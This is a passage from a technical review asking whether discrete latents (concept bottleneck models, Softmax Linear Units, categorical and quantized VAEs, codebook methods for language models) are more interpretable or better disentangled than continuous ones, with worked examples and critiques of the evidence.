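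Mahinpei and colleagues suggest treating the gap between soft and hard accuracy as a warning that the concepts are irrelevant to the task or need refining by an expert. A designer who sees only the hard model won't get this warning.

### Measuring leakage

A unit can match its own concept closely and still leak information about another. In another of Mahinpei and colleagues' experiments, the label depended on three independent yes-or-no concepts, but the model had units for only two. They scored each unit by AUC, which measures how well it separates "yes" from "no" and is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. After joint training, the two units scored 0.97 and 0.98 on their own concepts, but also about 0.75 on the missing third. The model predicted the label with an AUC of 0.999, although the true values of the two concepts allow only 0.875.

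*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that leakage doesn't directly harm a model's performance, which makes it hard to detect from performance. The paper proposes a test that starts with the concepts least correlated with the label. One simple classifier predicts the label from the true values of these concepts, and another predicts it from the model's outputs for the same concepts. If the second does much better, the outputs contain information about the label that the concepts don't.

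*Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied two published measures of leakage to four kinds of concept bottleneck model. Concept-task leakage is how much more a predicted concept reveals about the label than its true value does. Interconcept leakage is how much more two predicted concepts reveal about each other than their true values do. A model with no leakage scores zero on both.

| Model | Concept-task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
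|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The concept embedding model gives each concept a vector instead of a single number, and it leaked almost twice as much as the standard model on both measures. This fits the argument in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) that such vectors tend to amplify leakage because they can hold more information. That paper describes hard concepts as an ad hoc way of limiting the information that gets through.

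The energy-based model's leakage scores look nearly perfect, but *Measuring What Matters* explains that it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts. Training therefore doesn't reward it for encoding extra information in the concepts. A low leakage score is reassuring only if the model uses the concepts to predict the label. The scores also come from one training run per model, and the comparison doesn't include a hard model, so it can't show how much rounding would reduce them.

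### Softmax Linear Units

The neurons of a language model don't come with names. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tested whether a sharper activation function would make them easier to name. Working at Anthropic, they replaced the usual activation function in part of each layer with the softmax linear unit (SoLU):

$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \text{softmax}(x)$$

Here x is the list of inputs to a layer's neurons, and the softmax multiplies each one by its share of the total. Large values suppress small ones, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A single large value, as in (4, 0, 0, 0), barely changes, but a signal spread evenly over four neurons, (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size. Elhage and colleagues hoped this would push the model to give each feature its own neuron. The neurons' outputs are still continuous, so this tests sharpness rather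 than discreteness.

The researchers trained pairs of language models, one with SoLU and one without, in five sizes from one layer to 64. For each pair, three of the researchers rated 60 neurons from each model, mixed at random, without knowing which model a neuron came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron, looking at about 20 passages on which it fired strongly, and marked it as interpretable if one rule or category explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

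In the models with up to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, which had 50 billion parameters, it rose only from 33% to 42%. With 60 neurons per version, that is roughly 20 interpretable neurons against 25, which could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues don't know why the benefit shrank. They suggest, among other explanations, that neurons in larger models represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer than two minutes to recognise.

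Part of the gain in interpretability came from an added LayerNorm, an operation that rescales a vector to a standard average and spread. SoLU on its own made the models perform like ones 30–50% smaller, and Elhage and colleagues fixed this by adding the LayerNorm after the activation. When they added the LayerNorm to a 16-layer model without SoLU, its share of interpretable neurons was about halfway between that of the model with neither change and that of the model with both.

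The LayerNorm also undoes part of the sharpening. It turns (2, 0, 2, 0) and (0.2, 0, 0.2, 0) into the same vector, so a signal that SoLU has shrunk can return to full strength. The softmax divides every neuron's value by the same total, and the LayerNorm cancels that division:

$$\text{LN}(\text{SoLU}(x)) = \text{LN}(x \cdot e^{x})$$

The exponential still favours large values over small ones. But the raters looked at activations from before the LayerNorm, where weak signals are smaller than when they reach the rest of the model.

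Elhage and colleagues suspected that these weak signals carry features that don't have their own neurons. One of them checked this on a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", sorting about a thousand examples by whether they fit. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after the LayerNorm than before it. The sorting wasn't blind and covered only one neuron, but the result matches the group's impression of many other neurons. They concluded that SoLU may make some features easier to read and others harder, and that someone who looks only at the SoLU activations could wrongly believe they had seen everything.

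This weakens the main result, because the raters judged neurons by their strongest activations, which SoLU was designed to clean up. In a note added after publication, Elhage and colleagues say they have become more pessimistic about the measure. A neuron that has one meaning when it fires strongly may have several when it fires weakly, and they no longer think that having a single meaning at strong activations is a good guide for designing models. However, the rater who was least willing to ignore weak activations found a larger benefit than the other two, judging about 20% of neurons interpretable in the standard models and 60% in the SoLU models.

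### Varying the temperature itself

No experiment seems to have varied the temperature and measured how well people can read the units. Jang et al. and Maddison et al. studied how temperature affects training and loss, not readability. Work on concept bottleneck models compares soft units with hard ones but includes little on intermediate levels of sharpness. Elhage et al. compared two activation functions, each at one level of sharpness.

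For a two-way unit, lowering the temperature after training doesn't change the order in which inputs rank by activation. The 20 passages that activate the unit most strongly stay the same, so a name based on them does too. Weak activations get closer to zero and become easier to overlook. If sharper units do represent clearer concepts, the model must have learned something different by training with them.

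To test this, researchers would therefore need to train several copies of a model at different temperatures. Raters would name the units from examples across the whole range of activations and then predict their values on new inputs, while the researchers recorded how much the loss rose after rounding. Temperature also affects how noisy the gradients are, so a very sharp model might have less readable units because it had learned less. Comparing copies that had reached the same loss would help separate the effect of sharpness from the effect of poorer learning.

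## Do discrete latents separate known factors better?

Researchers can test whether latents match known factors without asking anyone to rate them. In several image datasets, a program or a robot sets every factor, such as an object's colour, shape and size, so each image comes with the correct values. Researchers train a model on the images alone, then check whether each latent tracks one factor, which would make the representation disentangled.

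Two studies compared discrete and continuous latents using this test. In *Learning Disentangled Discrete Representations* (2023), Friede, Reimers and colleagues replaced a VAE's Gaussian latents with categorical ones. Hsu and colleagues tested latent quantization, in which each latent takes one of ten learned values. In both studies, the discrete latents separated the factors better on most datasets. The main theoretical explanation is that continuous latents can rotate.

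### Why Gaussian latents can rotate

Rotating a slant latent s and a width latent w by 45 degrees mixes them into two latents without simple names, but a flexible decoder can undo the rotation exactly. The rotation also leaves the density under a standard normal prior unchanged, because that density depends only on s² + w², the squared distance from the origin, which rotation preserves. The prior and the reconstruction therefore don't favor the latents with simple names over the mixed ones.

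Most rotations don't map a grid of discrete values onto itself. Suppose two latents can each be −1, 0 or 1, which gives nine points. A 45-degree rotation moves (1, 0) to about (0.71, 0.71), which isn't one of the nine. A quarter turn does map the grid onto itself, but it only swaps the latents and reverses the sign of one, so each factor that matched a single latent still does.

Friede and colleagues also argue that noise in the encoder's output during training can help separate the factors. Because of this noise, the decoder sometimes receives a nearby code instead of the intended one, which does less damage if nearby codes stand for similar images. On a grid, the nearest codes are one step away along an axis, while diagonal ones are at least √2 times as far. So if the most similar images usually differ in only one factor, each factor should end up along its own axis.

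This argument requires ordered values, which ordinary categorical units don't have. Friede and colleagues therefore placed each unit's 64 categories at equal intervals along a line and gave the decoder the position instead of the one-hot vector. Their results come from this ordered grid and may not carry over to ordinary categorical units.

The premise about similar images also depends on the data, and Friede and colleagues present it as a hypothesis. They point out that even continuous factors often become discrete in pixel images. In one of their datasets, a circle's horizontal position varies continuously, but the images show only about 40 distinct positions.

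The rotation problem is specific to Gaussian latents. If two continuous latents are uniform between −1 and 1, the possible pairs fill a square, which looks different after a 45-degree turn. All the continuous models that Friede and colleagues tested had Gaussian latents, so their experiments can't separate the effect of discreteness from the effect of dropping the Gaussian prior.

### The encoder already prefers some axes

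A VAE may not be invariant to rotations of its latent space, even with a Gaussian prior. The usual encoder outputs a spread for each latent but no correlations between them (a diagonal covariance). Rolínek and colleagues argued in 2019 that this already favours some axes over others, and Friede and colleagues concede that such an encoder is generally not rotation-invariant.

A small calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose an image determines slant with a standard deviation of 0.1 and width with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the two errors are independent. An encoder with one latent for each can express this exactly. After a 45-degree rotation, both latents depend on both quantities, so their errors are correlated and the encoder can only approximate them. If the decoder is roughly linear over this range, the approximation costs

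$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{52^2}{100 \times 4} \approx 0.96 \text{ nats per image}$$

where 100 and 4 are the precisions of the original latents (one divided by the variance) and 52 is their average, which is the precision of each latent after the rotation.

The penalty almost disappears when the spreads are similar. It is about 0.02 nats for standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.12, and zero when they are equal. Friede and colleagues prove that the encoder's distribution can rotate freely in the equal case, which they expect when two factors affect the image about equally, as horizontal and vertical position do.

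They tested this on images of a circle that varied only in position, training 50 Gaussian and 50 categorical VAEs with two latents each. Even the best Gaussian models showed some rotation, while more than a quarter of the categorical ones lined up with the axes. So the grid helped where the Gaussian encoder didn't favor any orientation, but most of the categorical models were probably still misaligned, even on a dataset this simple.

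### Discreteness doesn't determine the factors

Discrete latents can't rotate by 45 degrees, but they can mix factors in other ways. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of red circles, red squares, blue circles and blue squares. Bit a gives the colour and bit b gives the shape. A third bit, a XOR b, is 1 when exactly one of a and b is 1.

| Object | a (colour) | b (shape) | a XOR b |
|---|---|---|---|
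| Red circle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red square | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue circle | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue square | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A model could encode colour as bit a and shape as bit b, or it could use a and (a XOR b). In both cases the bits are independent and each is 1 half the time, so a uniform prior gives both pairs the same probability. The decoder loses no information with the second pair, because it can compute the shape from the two bits. But the simplest description of the new bit is "red square or blue circle".

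There are 24 ways to assign the four two-bit codes to the four objects. In eight of them, one bit stands for colour (a) and the other for shape (b). In the other 16, one of the bits is a XOR b or its negation. Larger units can mix factors in the same way. If a and b each had ten possible values, one ten-way unit could encode a and the other the last digit of a + b.

Training may still favour the readable pair. A red circle and a blue circle differ only in colour, but both bits of the second pair change between them, so their codes are no longer neighbours. The second pair is also a problem for an encoder that chooses its bits independently when the input shows an object's shape but not its colour. The two bits are then uncertain but linked, and treating them as independent adds a penalty of up to log 2, or 0.69 nats. But training similarly favours nearby codes for similar objects and independent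 errors in Gaussian VAEs, so these aren't benefits of discreteness.

### What it takes to recover the factors

Friede and colleagues describe a more general result that Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019. A model can't identify the true factors from unlabeled data unless the model or the data has some additional structure, because infinitely many transformations of the factors produce the same distribution of data. A representation can therefore be disentangled with respect to one version of the factors and fully entangled with respect to another.

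This is also why a uniform prior isn't enough to fix the axes of continuous latents. We can convert two independent uniform latents to standard normal ones, rotate the pair, and convert them back. The new latents are also independent and uniform, but each depends on both of the originals. The XOR example is the discrete version of this construction.

*Discrete Causal Representation Learning* sets out assumptions that are strong enough to recover binary latents. In its model, K binary latents influence a set of measured variables. For example, the latents could be a student's skills and the measured variables could be answers to test questions. The main assumptions are:

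- Every combination of latents has some chance of occurring, and the independences among the latents are exactly those that their causal graph implies.
- Once the latents are fixed, the measured variables are independent of each other, and each follows a known family of distributions that meets some technical conditions.
- Each latent affects at least three measured variables, in a pattern that requires at least 2K + 1 variables in total.
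- The set of variables that one latent affects never contains the whole set that another affects.
- Each measured variable depends on a score, which is higher when all the latents that affect the variable are on than when any of them is off.

Under these conditions, the distribution of the data determines the latents up to their order, except for a negligible set of parameter values. At first in the proof, any reassignment of the 2ᴷ codes might fit the data, which gives 40,320 possibilities for three latents. The condition on overlapping sets leaves only changes of order and swaps of 0 and 1 within a latent, reducing the possibilities to 48. The condition on scores rules out the swaps, which leaves 6.

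The condition on overlapping sets excludes the XOR code. Suppose some questions test only skill a and the others test only skill b. If we describe the students by a and (a XOR b) instead, the questions about b depend on both latents. Latent a then affects every question, so its set contains the other latent's set, which the condition forbids.

Real data may not meet this condition. If every question about fractions also requires addition, the set of questions that require addition contains the set about fractions. In an image, moving an object horizontally or vertically can change almost any pixel, so the sets of pixels affected by the two movements may be nearly identical.

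Researchers can also recover continuous latents under suitable assumptions. According to *Discrete Causal Representation Learning*, existing results typically leave only their order and individual scales undetermined, so the factors stay separate. This separation therefore comes from the extra assumptions, and discreteness only removes the arbitrary scale.

### What the scores measure

Without a guarantee, researchers have to measure how well a trained model separated the factors. Hsu and colleagues propose a set of scores called InfoMEC, for modularity, explicitness and compactness. Modularity and compactness start from the mutual information between each factor s_i and each latent z_j, divided by the factor's entropy:

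$$\text{NMI}_{ij} = \frac{I(s_i; z_j)}{H(s_i)}$$

This is the share of the uncertainty about the factor that disappears when we learn the latent's value. Suppose a model with three latents produces these shares:

| Factor | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Shape | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

Modularity measures whether each latent is informative about only one factor. It takes the largest entry in each column as a fraction of the column's total, averages these fractions over the latents, and rescales the result so that 0 is the worst possible value and 1 is the best:

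$$\text{InfoM} = \frac{\dfrac{1}{n_z}\displaystyle\sum_{j}\dfrac{\max_i \text{NMI}_{ij}}{\sum_i \text{NMI}_{ij}} - \dfrac{1}{n_s}}{1 - \dfrac{1}{n_s}}$$

Here n_z is the number of latents and n_s is the number of factors. Each column in the example has a single non-zero entry, so modularity is 1.

Compactness is the same calculation applied to the rows, so it measures whether each factor is in only one latent. Colour is split evenly between two latents, which lowers compactness to about 0.63. Hsu and colleagues consider modularity more important, and this seems right for naming latents. A person could label both of the first two latents "colour", but would have no simple label for a latent that mixes colour and shape.

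Explicitness measures how well a linear model can predict each factor from all the latents together. It penalises the XOR code because no linear rule can recover shape from a and (a XOR b). Explicitness is 1 for colour and 0 for shape, an average of 0.5. Modularity doesn't give a usable score for this code, because a XOR b alone contains no information about colour or shape, so its column contains only zeros and the formula divides zero by zero.

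Friede and colleagues focus on an older score, the mutual information gap (MIG). It subtracts the second-highest entry in each factor's row from the highest, then averages the differences. The example scores 0 for colour and 0.9 for shape, so its MIG is 0.45. Like compactness, MIG penalises a model for spreading a factor over several latents, but it doesn't directly measure whether a latent mixes factors.

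The same models can score very differently on different metrics. On Cars3D, a dataset of rendered cars, Friede and colleagues' categorical VAEs had a median MIG of 8.5% but a median of 100% on a metric that tests whether a classifier can identify the factor that pairs of images share.

### Categorical and Gaussian VAEs

Friede and colleagues compared the two kinds of VAE on six datasets, using the same network design and ten latents for each. They trained 300 models of each kind per dataset and scored them on six metrics. The categorical models had the better median score in 31 of the 36 combinations of dataset and metric.

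The categorical models had a median MIG 50% to 336% higher than the Gaussian models on five of the six datasets. The largest gain was on dSprites, a dataset of simple white shapes, where the Gaussian models scored only about 4 out of 100 and the categorical models scored 17.4.

FactorVAE is one way to improve a Gaussian VAE without making it discrete. It adds a penalty on statistical dependence between the latents. Friede and colleagues applied the same penalty to their categorical model. The table gives the median MIG in percent.

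| Dataset | Categorical, no penalty | Gaussian with penalty | Categorical with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 17.4 | 17.4 | 21.7 |
| dSprites in colour | 9.4 | 14.3 | 15.5 |
| SmallNORB | 19.0 | 25.3 | 23.2 |
| Cars3D | 8.5 | 9.0 | 14.9 |
| Shapes3D | 28.8 | 34.7 | 42.4 |
| MPI3D | 12.8 | 11.1 | 30.5 |

The Gaussian model with the penalty did at least as well as the categorical model without it on every dataset except MPI3D, which shows a real robot arm holding objects. On the other datasets, using categories was therefore no more effective than adding the penalty to a continuous model. Combining categories with the penalty gave the highest median on every dataset except SmallNORB.

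The medians don't show how much the results vary between runs. On MPI3D, the middle half of the penalised Gaussian models scored between 6.9 and 31.3, and the middle half of the penalised categorical models scored between 26.0 and 32.1. The upper ends are almost the same, so the categorical models were more reliable on this dataset but not much better at their best. On the coloured version of dSprites, the two ranges were nearly identical.

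Some of the categorical models never became fully discrete. The encoder's probabilities stayed spread over several categories, so the decoder received positions between the grid points. Friede and colleagues measured this with the straight-through gap, which is how much the training objective changed when they rounded each unit to its most likely category. Models with smaller gaps tended to have higher MIG scores. Choosing models by the smallest gap raised the score on dSprites from the median of 21.7 to 39.5, and the average improvement over the six datasets was 22%.

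This is some evidence that discreteness itself matters, because it compares models of the same kind. But Friede and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation isn't strong. A model that trained poorly for some other reason might end up both less discrete and less disentangled.

Categories also make it easy to use prior knowledge about how many values a factor can take. If a designer knows that objects come in two sizes, they can switch off all but two of the categories in the unit for size. Friede and colleagues tried this in models that also learned from 1,000 labeled images. The restriction raised the median MIG from 39.2 to 52.1 on MPI3D and from 15.8 to 25.3 on SmallNORB, but it made almost no difference on either version of dSprites.

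### Latent quantization and weight decay

Hsu and colleagues tested their method on Shapes3D, MPI3D and two datasets of computer-generated scenes, Falcor3D and Isaac3D. They trained every model without labels and gave it twice as many latents as the dataset had factors. Their continuous baselines were a plain autoencoder and three models designed for disentanglement. β-VAE changes the weight of the Kullback–Leibler penalty, β-TCVAE penalises dependence between latents, and BioAE puts biologically inspired limits on the latents' activity. They also tested a VQ-VAE that selects each latent's value separately from a shared codebook.

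The table shows the InfoMEC scores, averaged over the four datasets, including versions with and without strong weight decay (the penalty on large parameters).

| Model | Modularity | Explicitness | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.26 |
| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| BioAE | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| VQ-VAE | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.39 |
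| VQ-VAE with strong weight decay | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| Latent quantization, no weight decay | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| Latent quantization, one list of values for all latents | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Latent quantization, full method | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The full method had the highest modularity by a wide margin. It also led on an older set of metrics, which measures how much decision trees rely on each latent, scoring 0.59 compared with 0.37 for the best continuous model. On Shapes3D, its modularity was 0.95, compared with 0.61 for the best continuous model, but on Falcor3D it tied with β-VAE at 0.71.

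Quantization seems to explain more of the gain over the plain autoencoder than weight decay does. Quantization alone raised modularity from 0.40 to 0.63, and adding weight decay raised it to 0.76. Hsu and colleagues also tuned the plain autoencoder's weight decay on each dataset, but they tried higher values for the quantized model.

The comparison with the other continuous models is less clear. Without weight decay, latent quantization scored only 0.04 higher than β-VAE. Hsu and colleagues tuned only the strength of each model's own penalty for β-VAE, β-TCVAE and BioAE. Weight decay helped both discrete autoencoders, so it might have helped these models too.

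They also added quantization to a version of InfoGAN. Modularity was 0.50 with continuous latents and tuned weight decay, 0.61 with quantization alone, and 0.63 with quantization and weight decay. Weight decay mattered much less in this model, so these results are better evidence for quantization itself.

VQ-VAE's codes have no order, yet with strong weight decay the model had higher average modularity than any of the continuous models. So an ordered grid isn't necessary for good separation, although it may help. Ordered values do let a user move gradually from one value to the next, which Hsu and colleagues point out isn't possible with codebook vectors.

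To see how the decoder uses the latents, they changed one latent at a time and looked at the resulting images. On Isaac3D, changing a latent in the quantized model usually changed one factor, and sometimes two. The same changes in BioAE had less regular effects and often produced poor images.

Quantization did make some results worse. On MPI3D, explicitness was 0.63, compared with 0.72 for the plain autoencoder. On Shapes3D, the quantized model's reconstructions scored 32.9 decibels, compared with 37.3 for the plain autoencoder. The quantized model's squared error was therefore nearly three times as large, though both errors are small and Hsu and colleagues describe the reconstructions as uncompromised.

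### Is the comparison fair?

A latent with only ten possible values has little room for a second factor. Suppose a dataset has ten colours, numbered 0 to 9, and four shapes, numbered 0 to 3. A continuous latent equal to the colour number plus a tenth of the shape number reveals both factors completely. If these are the only factors, its modularity is 0. Rounding the latent to the nearest whole number makes it reveal only the colour, which raises its modularity to 1.

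Both scores are correct, since only the continuous model's decoder receives the decimals. But the quantized model's higher score could mean that it organised its latents better, or just that rounding removed some stray information. To find out, one could round the latents of a trained continuous model to ten values, retrain its decoder, and compare its modularity and reconstructions with those of the quantized model.

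The two kinds of latent also need different methods for estimating mutual information. With discrete latents, researchers can count how often each combination of values occurs. Earlier studies, including the one whose protocol Friede and colleagues adopted, sorted continuous values into bins and counted those. Hsu and colleagues found that the choice of bins drastically changed the scores. They instead used an estimator based on distances between nearby data points, and its results barely depended on its settings.

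The treatment of unused latents matters as well. A continuous latent that the decoder ignores still varies slightly, so researchers need a cutoff below which they leave it out. Hsu and colleagues dropped continuous latents whose range was less than a twentieth of the largest one. For β-VAE on Falcor3D, this raised modularity from 0.47 to 0.71, level with the quantized model. Without that step, the quantized model would have appeared far ahead. (The decoded images support the step, since changing the dropped latents had no effect on them.)

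Explicitness appears to be especially sensitive to how researchers represent a discrete code. In the first version of their paper, Hsu and colleagues reported an explicitness of 0.22 for the VQ-VAE with weight decay, which they attributed to having to score its categorical codes instead of its vectors. In the final version, the VQ-VAE scored 0.87, the highest of any model, while its modularity hardly changed. A likely reason is that they changed how they fed the codes to the linear model used to measure explicitness. A linear model can do little with an arbitrary code number such as 317, but it can learn a separate weight for each position of a one-hot vector.

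The datasets may also give discrete latents an advantage. Almost all of their factors take a fixed set of values, and Hsu and colleagues worry that they have fitted their method to this feature, so they call for new benchmarks with continuous factors. Their models could still represent factors with up to 40 values, four times as many as a single latent could represent, by spreading each factor over several latents. This keeps modularity high but lowers compactness, and anyone who wants to read the factor has to combine the latents first.

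## Do people find discrete codes easier to understand?

Scores such as modularity measure whether a latent matches a labeled factor, but not whether a person can work out what the latent means. Testing this requires human evaluators, or language models standing in for them, and a continuous representation to compare with the discrete one. The closest studies usually include only the evaluators or only the comparison.

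### Guessing a prediction from a word cloud

Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, asked people to interpret codes that stand for a language model's hidden vectors. Their method, CLVQ-VAE, takes the vector that a lower layer produces for each word and replaces it with one of 400 codebook vectors. A decoder then predicts what a higher layer will produce. (The decoder also sees the original vectors, so the codes aren't a complete record of what it uses.)

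The language model classified film reviews as positive or negative. To explain a prediction, the researchers found the word that contributed most to it, looked up that word's code, and drew a word cloud of the training words that shared the code. Fourteen annotators saw the word clouds for 19 sentences, but not the sentences themselves, the model's predictions or the correct answers. They guessed each prediction and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. They did the same for word clouds from hierarchical clustering, an older method that groups similar word vectors.

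| | Codebook | Clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses that matched the model's prediction | 78.2% | 54.1% |
| Agreement between annotators (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.864 | 0.59 |
| Average confidence | 8.4 | 6.0 |

Fleiss' kappa is 0 if annotators agree only as often as chance would predict, and 1 if they always agree.

The study compares two discrete codes, because the clustering also assigned each word to exactly one of 400 groups. If anything, the study shows how unhelpful a discrete code can be. The model predicted "positive" for about half of the sentences, so 54% is barely better than chance. The annotators still agreed with each other moderately well about the clustering word clouds, which means they often drew the same wrong conclusion.

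The sample is also small. Because the annotators mostly agreed about each codebook word cloud, their 266 guesses are closer to 19 independent observations. The two success rates correspond to about 15 and 10 sentences out of 19. If we treat each sentence as one observation, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.17, though a test that pairs each sentence's two results might be more sensitive.

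Garg and colleagues chose the sentences so that the model had misclassified about half of them. They argue that the codes reflect the model's logic because annotators could recover its prediction even when it was wrong. The overall rate of 78% is weak evidence for this. If annotators guessed correctly whenever the model was right, they could reach that rate by matching only a little over half of its mistakes.

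Codes can also score well on this task just by revealing the model's prediction. A code with two values, one shown as a word cloud of praise and the other as a word cloud of complaints, would score 100% if it always matched the prediction, but people would learn nothing from it about how the model reached that prediction. The CLVQ-VAE codes do tend to match a review's sentiment. For RoBERTa, one of the models, an average of 69% of the words with a given code came from reviews with the same label, compared with 50% for random codes.

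### Language models as judges

Garg and colleagues also had four language models (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash) score each code from 1 to 3 for how plausibly it explained a prediction. This comparison did include a continuous method, a sparse autoencoder that, like CLVQ-VAE, predicts the higher layer from the lower one.

| Method | Average rating | Pairwise comparisons won | Settings where it came first | Settings where it came last |
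|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLVQ-VAE | 1.890 | 66.7% | 1/3 | none |
| Codebook for a single layer | 1.823 | 44.4% | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.800 | 44.4% | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Clustering | 1.675 | 44.4% | 1/6 | 1/3 |

A setting is a combination of a language model and a dataset. The paper doesn't give the last two columns, but they can be calculated from its win rates and mean reciprocal ranks if there were no ties. A method's reciprocal rank is 1 if it comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on. CLVQ-VAE's mean reciprocal rank was 0.611, which is the average of 1, 1/2 and 1/3.

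The discrete code's advantage looks smaller than the CLVQ-VAE paper suggests. The abstract says that judges ranked CLVQ-VAE first in 66.7% of comparisons, but this is the share of head-to-head comparisons in which its average rating was higher. CLVQ-VAE and the sparse autoencoder each came first in a third of the settings, though the sparse autoencoder also came last in half of them. Their average ratings differed by 0.09, about a tenth of the standard deviation of the ratings.

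For every method, the judges saw only the common words or example sentences that belonged to a single unit, never a continuous code as such. A sparse autoencoder describes each word with several units at different strengths, so this format leaves out most of its description and turns the rest into a discrete label. A unit with no training words of its own also automatically scored 1. This was probably a bigger problem for the sparse autoencoder, which had at least 24,576 units, than for a codebook of 400.

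The judges had an easier task than the human annotators. They saw the sentence and the model's prediction, then decided whether a list of words could support that prediction. Their instructions were to be flexible and to give the top rating to any list with a recognisable theme that fit. The prompt also labeled each list with its configuration's name, which could bias a judge if the name revealed the method.

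Agreement among the judges varied by dataset. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.90 for toxic comments, 0.48 for film reviews and 0.23 for news articles. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are sensitive to the prompt's wording.

The judges and the annotators both preferred CLVQ-VAE to clustering, which is mild evidence that the judges can tell which codes people find readable. But people never rated the sparse autoencoder, so the one comparison between discrete and continuous codes has no human check. Such checks matter because language models can be too generous as judges. Huang and colleagues found that even the neuron descriptions that GPT-4 scored most highly often failed on new sentences. A vague description is less likely to pass if the judge has to predict when a unit fires, as in the test Quirke and colleagues ran on binary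 and continuous units.

Largely the same researchers used a more careful procedure in a later study, *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026). They trained a codebook on the last layer of four language models and compared it with hierarchical clustering and K-means, a faster clustering method. Three judges (Claude Haiku, Gemini Flash and DeepSeek) ranked the three methods' explanations for 600 examples, 50 from each of 12 settings. The researchers shuffled the explanations because judges may favour whichever comes first. They settled each example by majority vote and dropped those on which no two judges agreed.

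The codebook had the best average rank in 8 of the 12 settings. But all three methods assign each word to one group, so this again compares discrete codes with each other. Yu and colleagues also compared their codebook with sparse autoencoders, but only by removing concepts from the model's hidden vectors, not by asking judges about them.

The results are mixed even when comparing only discrete codes. The codebook ranked best on all three datasets for BERT and Qwen but on none for Llama. Its five wins outside BERT were by 0.05 to 0.23 of a rank. K-means won only on news articles with Llama, by 0.73 of a rank, although the judges agreed poorly in that setting.

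### Choosing a level of detail

People can also use discrete codes without naming each one. In *Human-Guided Complexity-Controlled Abstractions*, Peng, Tucker and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose between codes that describe the same images in more or less detail. For example, a birdwatcher may want a category for each species, while a child may only want to separate red birds from yellow ones.

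Their model, VQ-VIB_C, compares the encoder's output h with every vector ζ_j in a codebook and picks one at random, favouring those nearby:

$$P(\zeta_j \mid h) \propto e^{-\|h - \zeta_j\|^2}$$

The researchers first trained the model to recognise ten types of clothing. They then gradually increased a penalty on the entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's choice of code. Codes that lie close together make the choice uncertain, so the penalty favours a few codes that are far apart. The researchers saved copies of the encoder as the penalty increased and used the decoder to turn each code into a picture, called a prototype.

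An early copy had several prototypes for some types of clothing, such as separate ones for two kinds of handbag. A later copy had a single prototype for T-shirts, pullovers, coats, shirts and dresses.

The best level of detail depends on the task. Peng and colleagues gave each copy the new task of sorting the clothes into tops, shoes and everything else after seeing one labeled example of each. Accuracy peaked at about 70% with an intermediate number of codes. Three examples didn't cover enough of the codes when there were too many, and the model couldn't tell the categories apart when there were too few. For instance, a single code for shirts and dresses mixes tops with "everything else".

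A continuous β-VAE reached about 40% on the same task, and VQ-VIB_N, an earlier codebook model, reached about 55%. These figures measure how well a classifier learns from three examples, not how well people understand the codes. Images that share a code automatically get the same label, which is a big advantage when labels are scarce. The advantage shrank when the model described each image with two or four codes instead of one, and the paper notes that combining many discrete codes approximates a continuous representation.

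In the user study, people who looked at the prototypes could identify a suitable level of detail for a task. Peng and colleagues conclude that people can help choose a model for a new task when they can see the model's discrete codes.

In the version of the questionnaire prepared for peer review, participants imagined a robot that sorts clothes. They chose one of four points on a graph of the robot's errors, then one of four sets of prototypes. The questionnaire therefore compared the discrete code with a graph, which doesn't show which clothes the robot groups together. A β-VAE can also produce pictures, so comparing the discrete code with those would have been fairer.

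Participants were also instructed to look for a small number of images that roughly matched the three categories, so they could answer by counting the pictures and recognising the clothes. This is a realistic way to use a codebook, but it is easier than working out what an unfamiliar code means.

The short list of prototypes in VQ-VIB_C came mainly from the entropy penalty. A codebook alone didn't guarantee a short list. When the researchers compressed VQ-VIB_N, which also has a codebook, it kept using many codes, and each prototype became blurrier.

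### Editing an invented language

An earlier study, *Emergence of Machine Language*, set out to compare discrete and continuous representations directly. In its experiments, one network describes an image with a string of letters, and a second network uses the string to pick the image out of a group of five. The networks develop the language themselves. With handwritten digits, the second network picked the right image 97% of the time.

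The paper compares both kinds of representation on robustness and generalisation, but not on interpretability. Classifiers trained on a tenth of the data recognised 94.0% of clean digits from the letters and 97.1% from continuous features. With random noise in the images, they recognised 91.4% from the letters and 84.1% from continuous features. To study interpretability, the researchers edited strings of letters and watched the second network's choices, but they didn't edit the continuous features or ask anyone else to interpret either representation.

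In one example, the string for a 0 was RAAAAAAA. When the researchers replaced its ending with MUMU, which came from the string for a 9, the second network switched its answer to 9, though it still gave 0 a probability of 0.39. Changing RAAAAAAA to QAAAAAAA made it choose 8. These edits are interventions, so they are better evidence than names alone. But the paper shows only a handful of edits, all successful, so readers can't tell how often an edit would have the expected effect.

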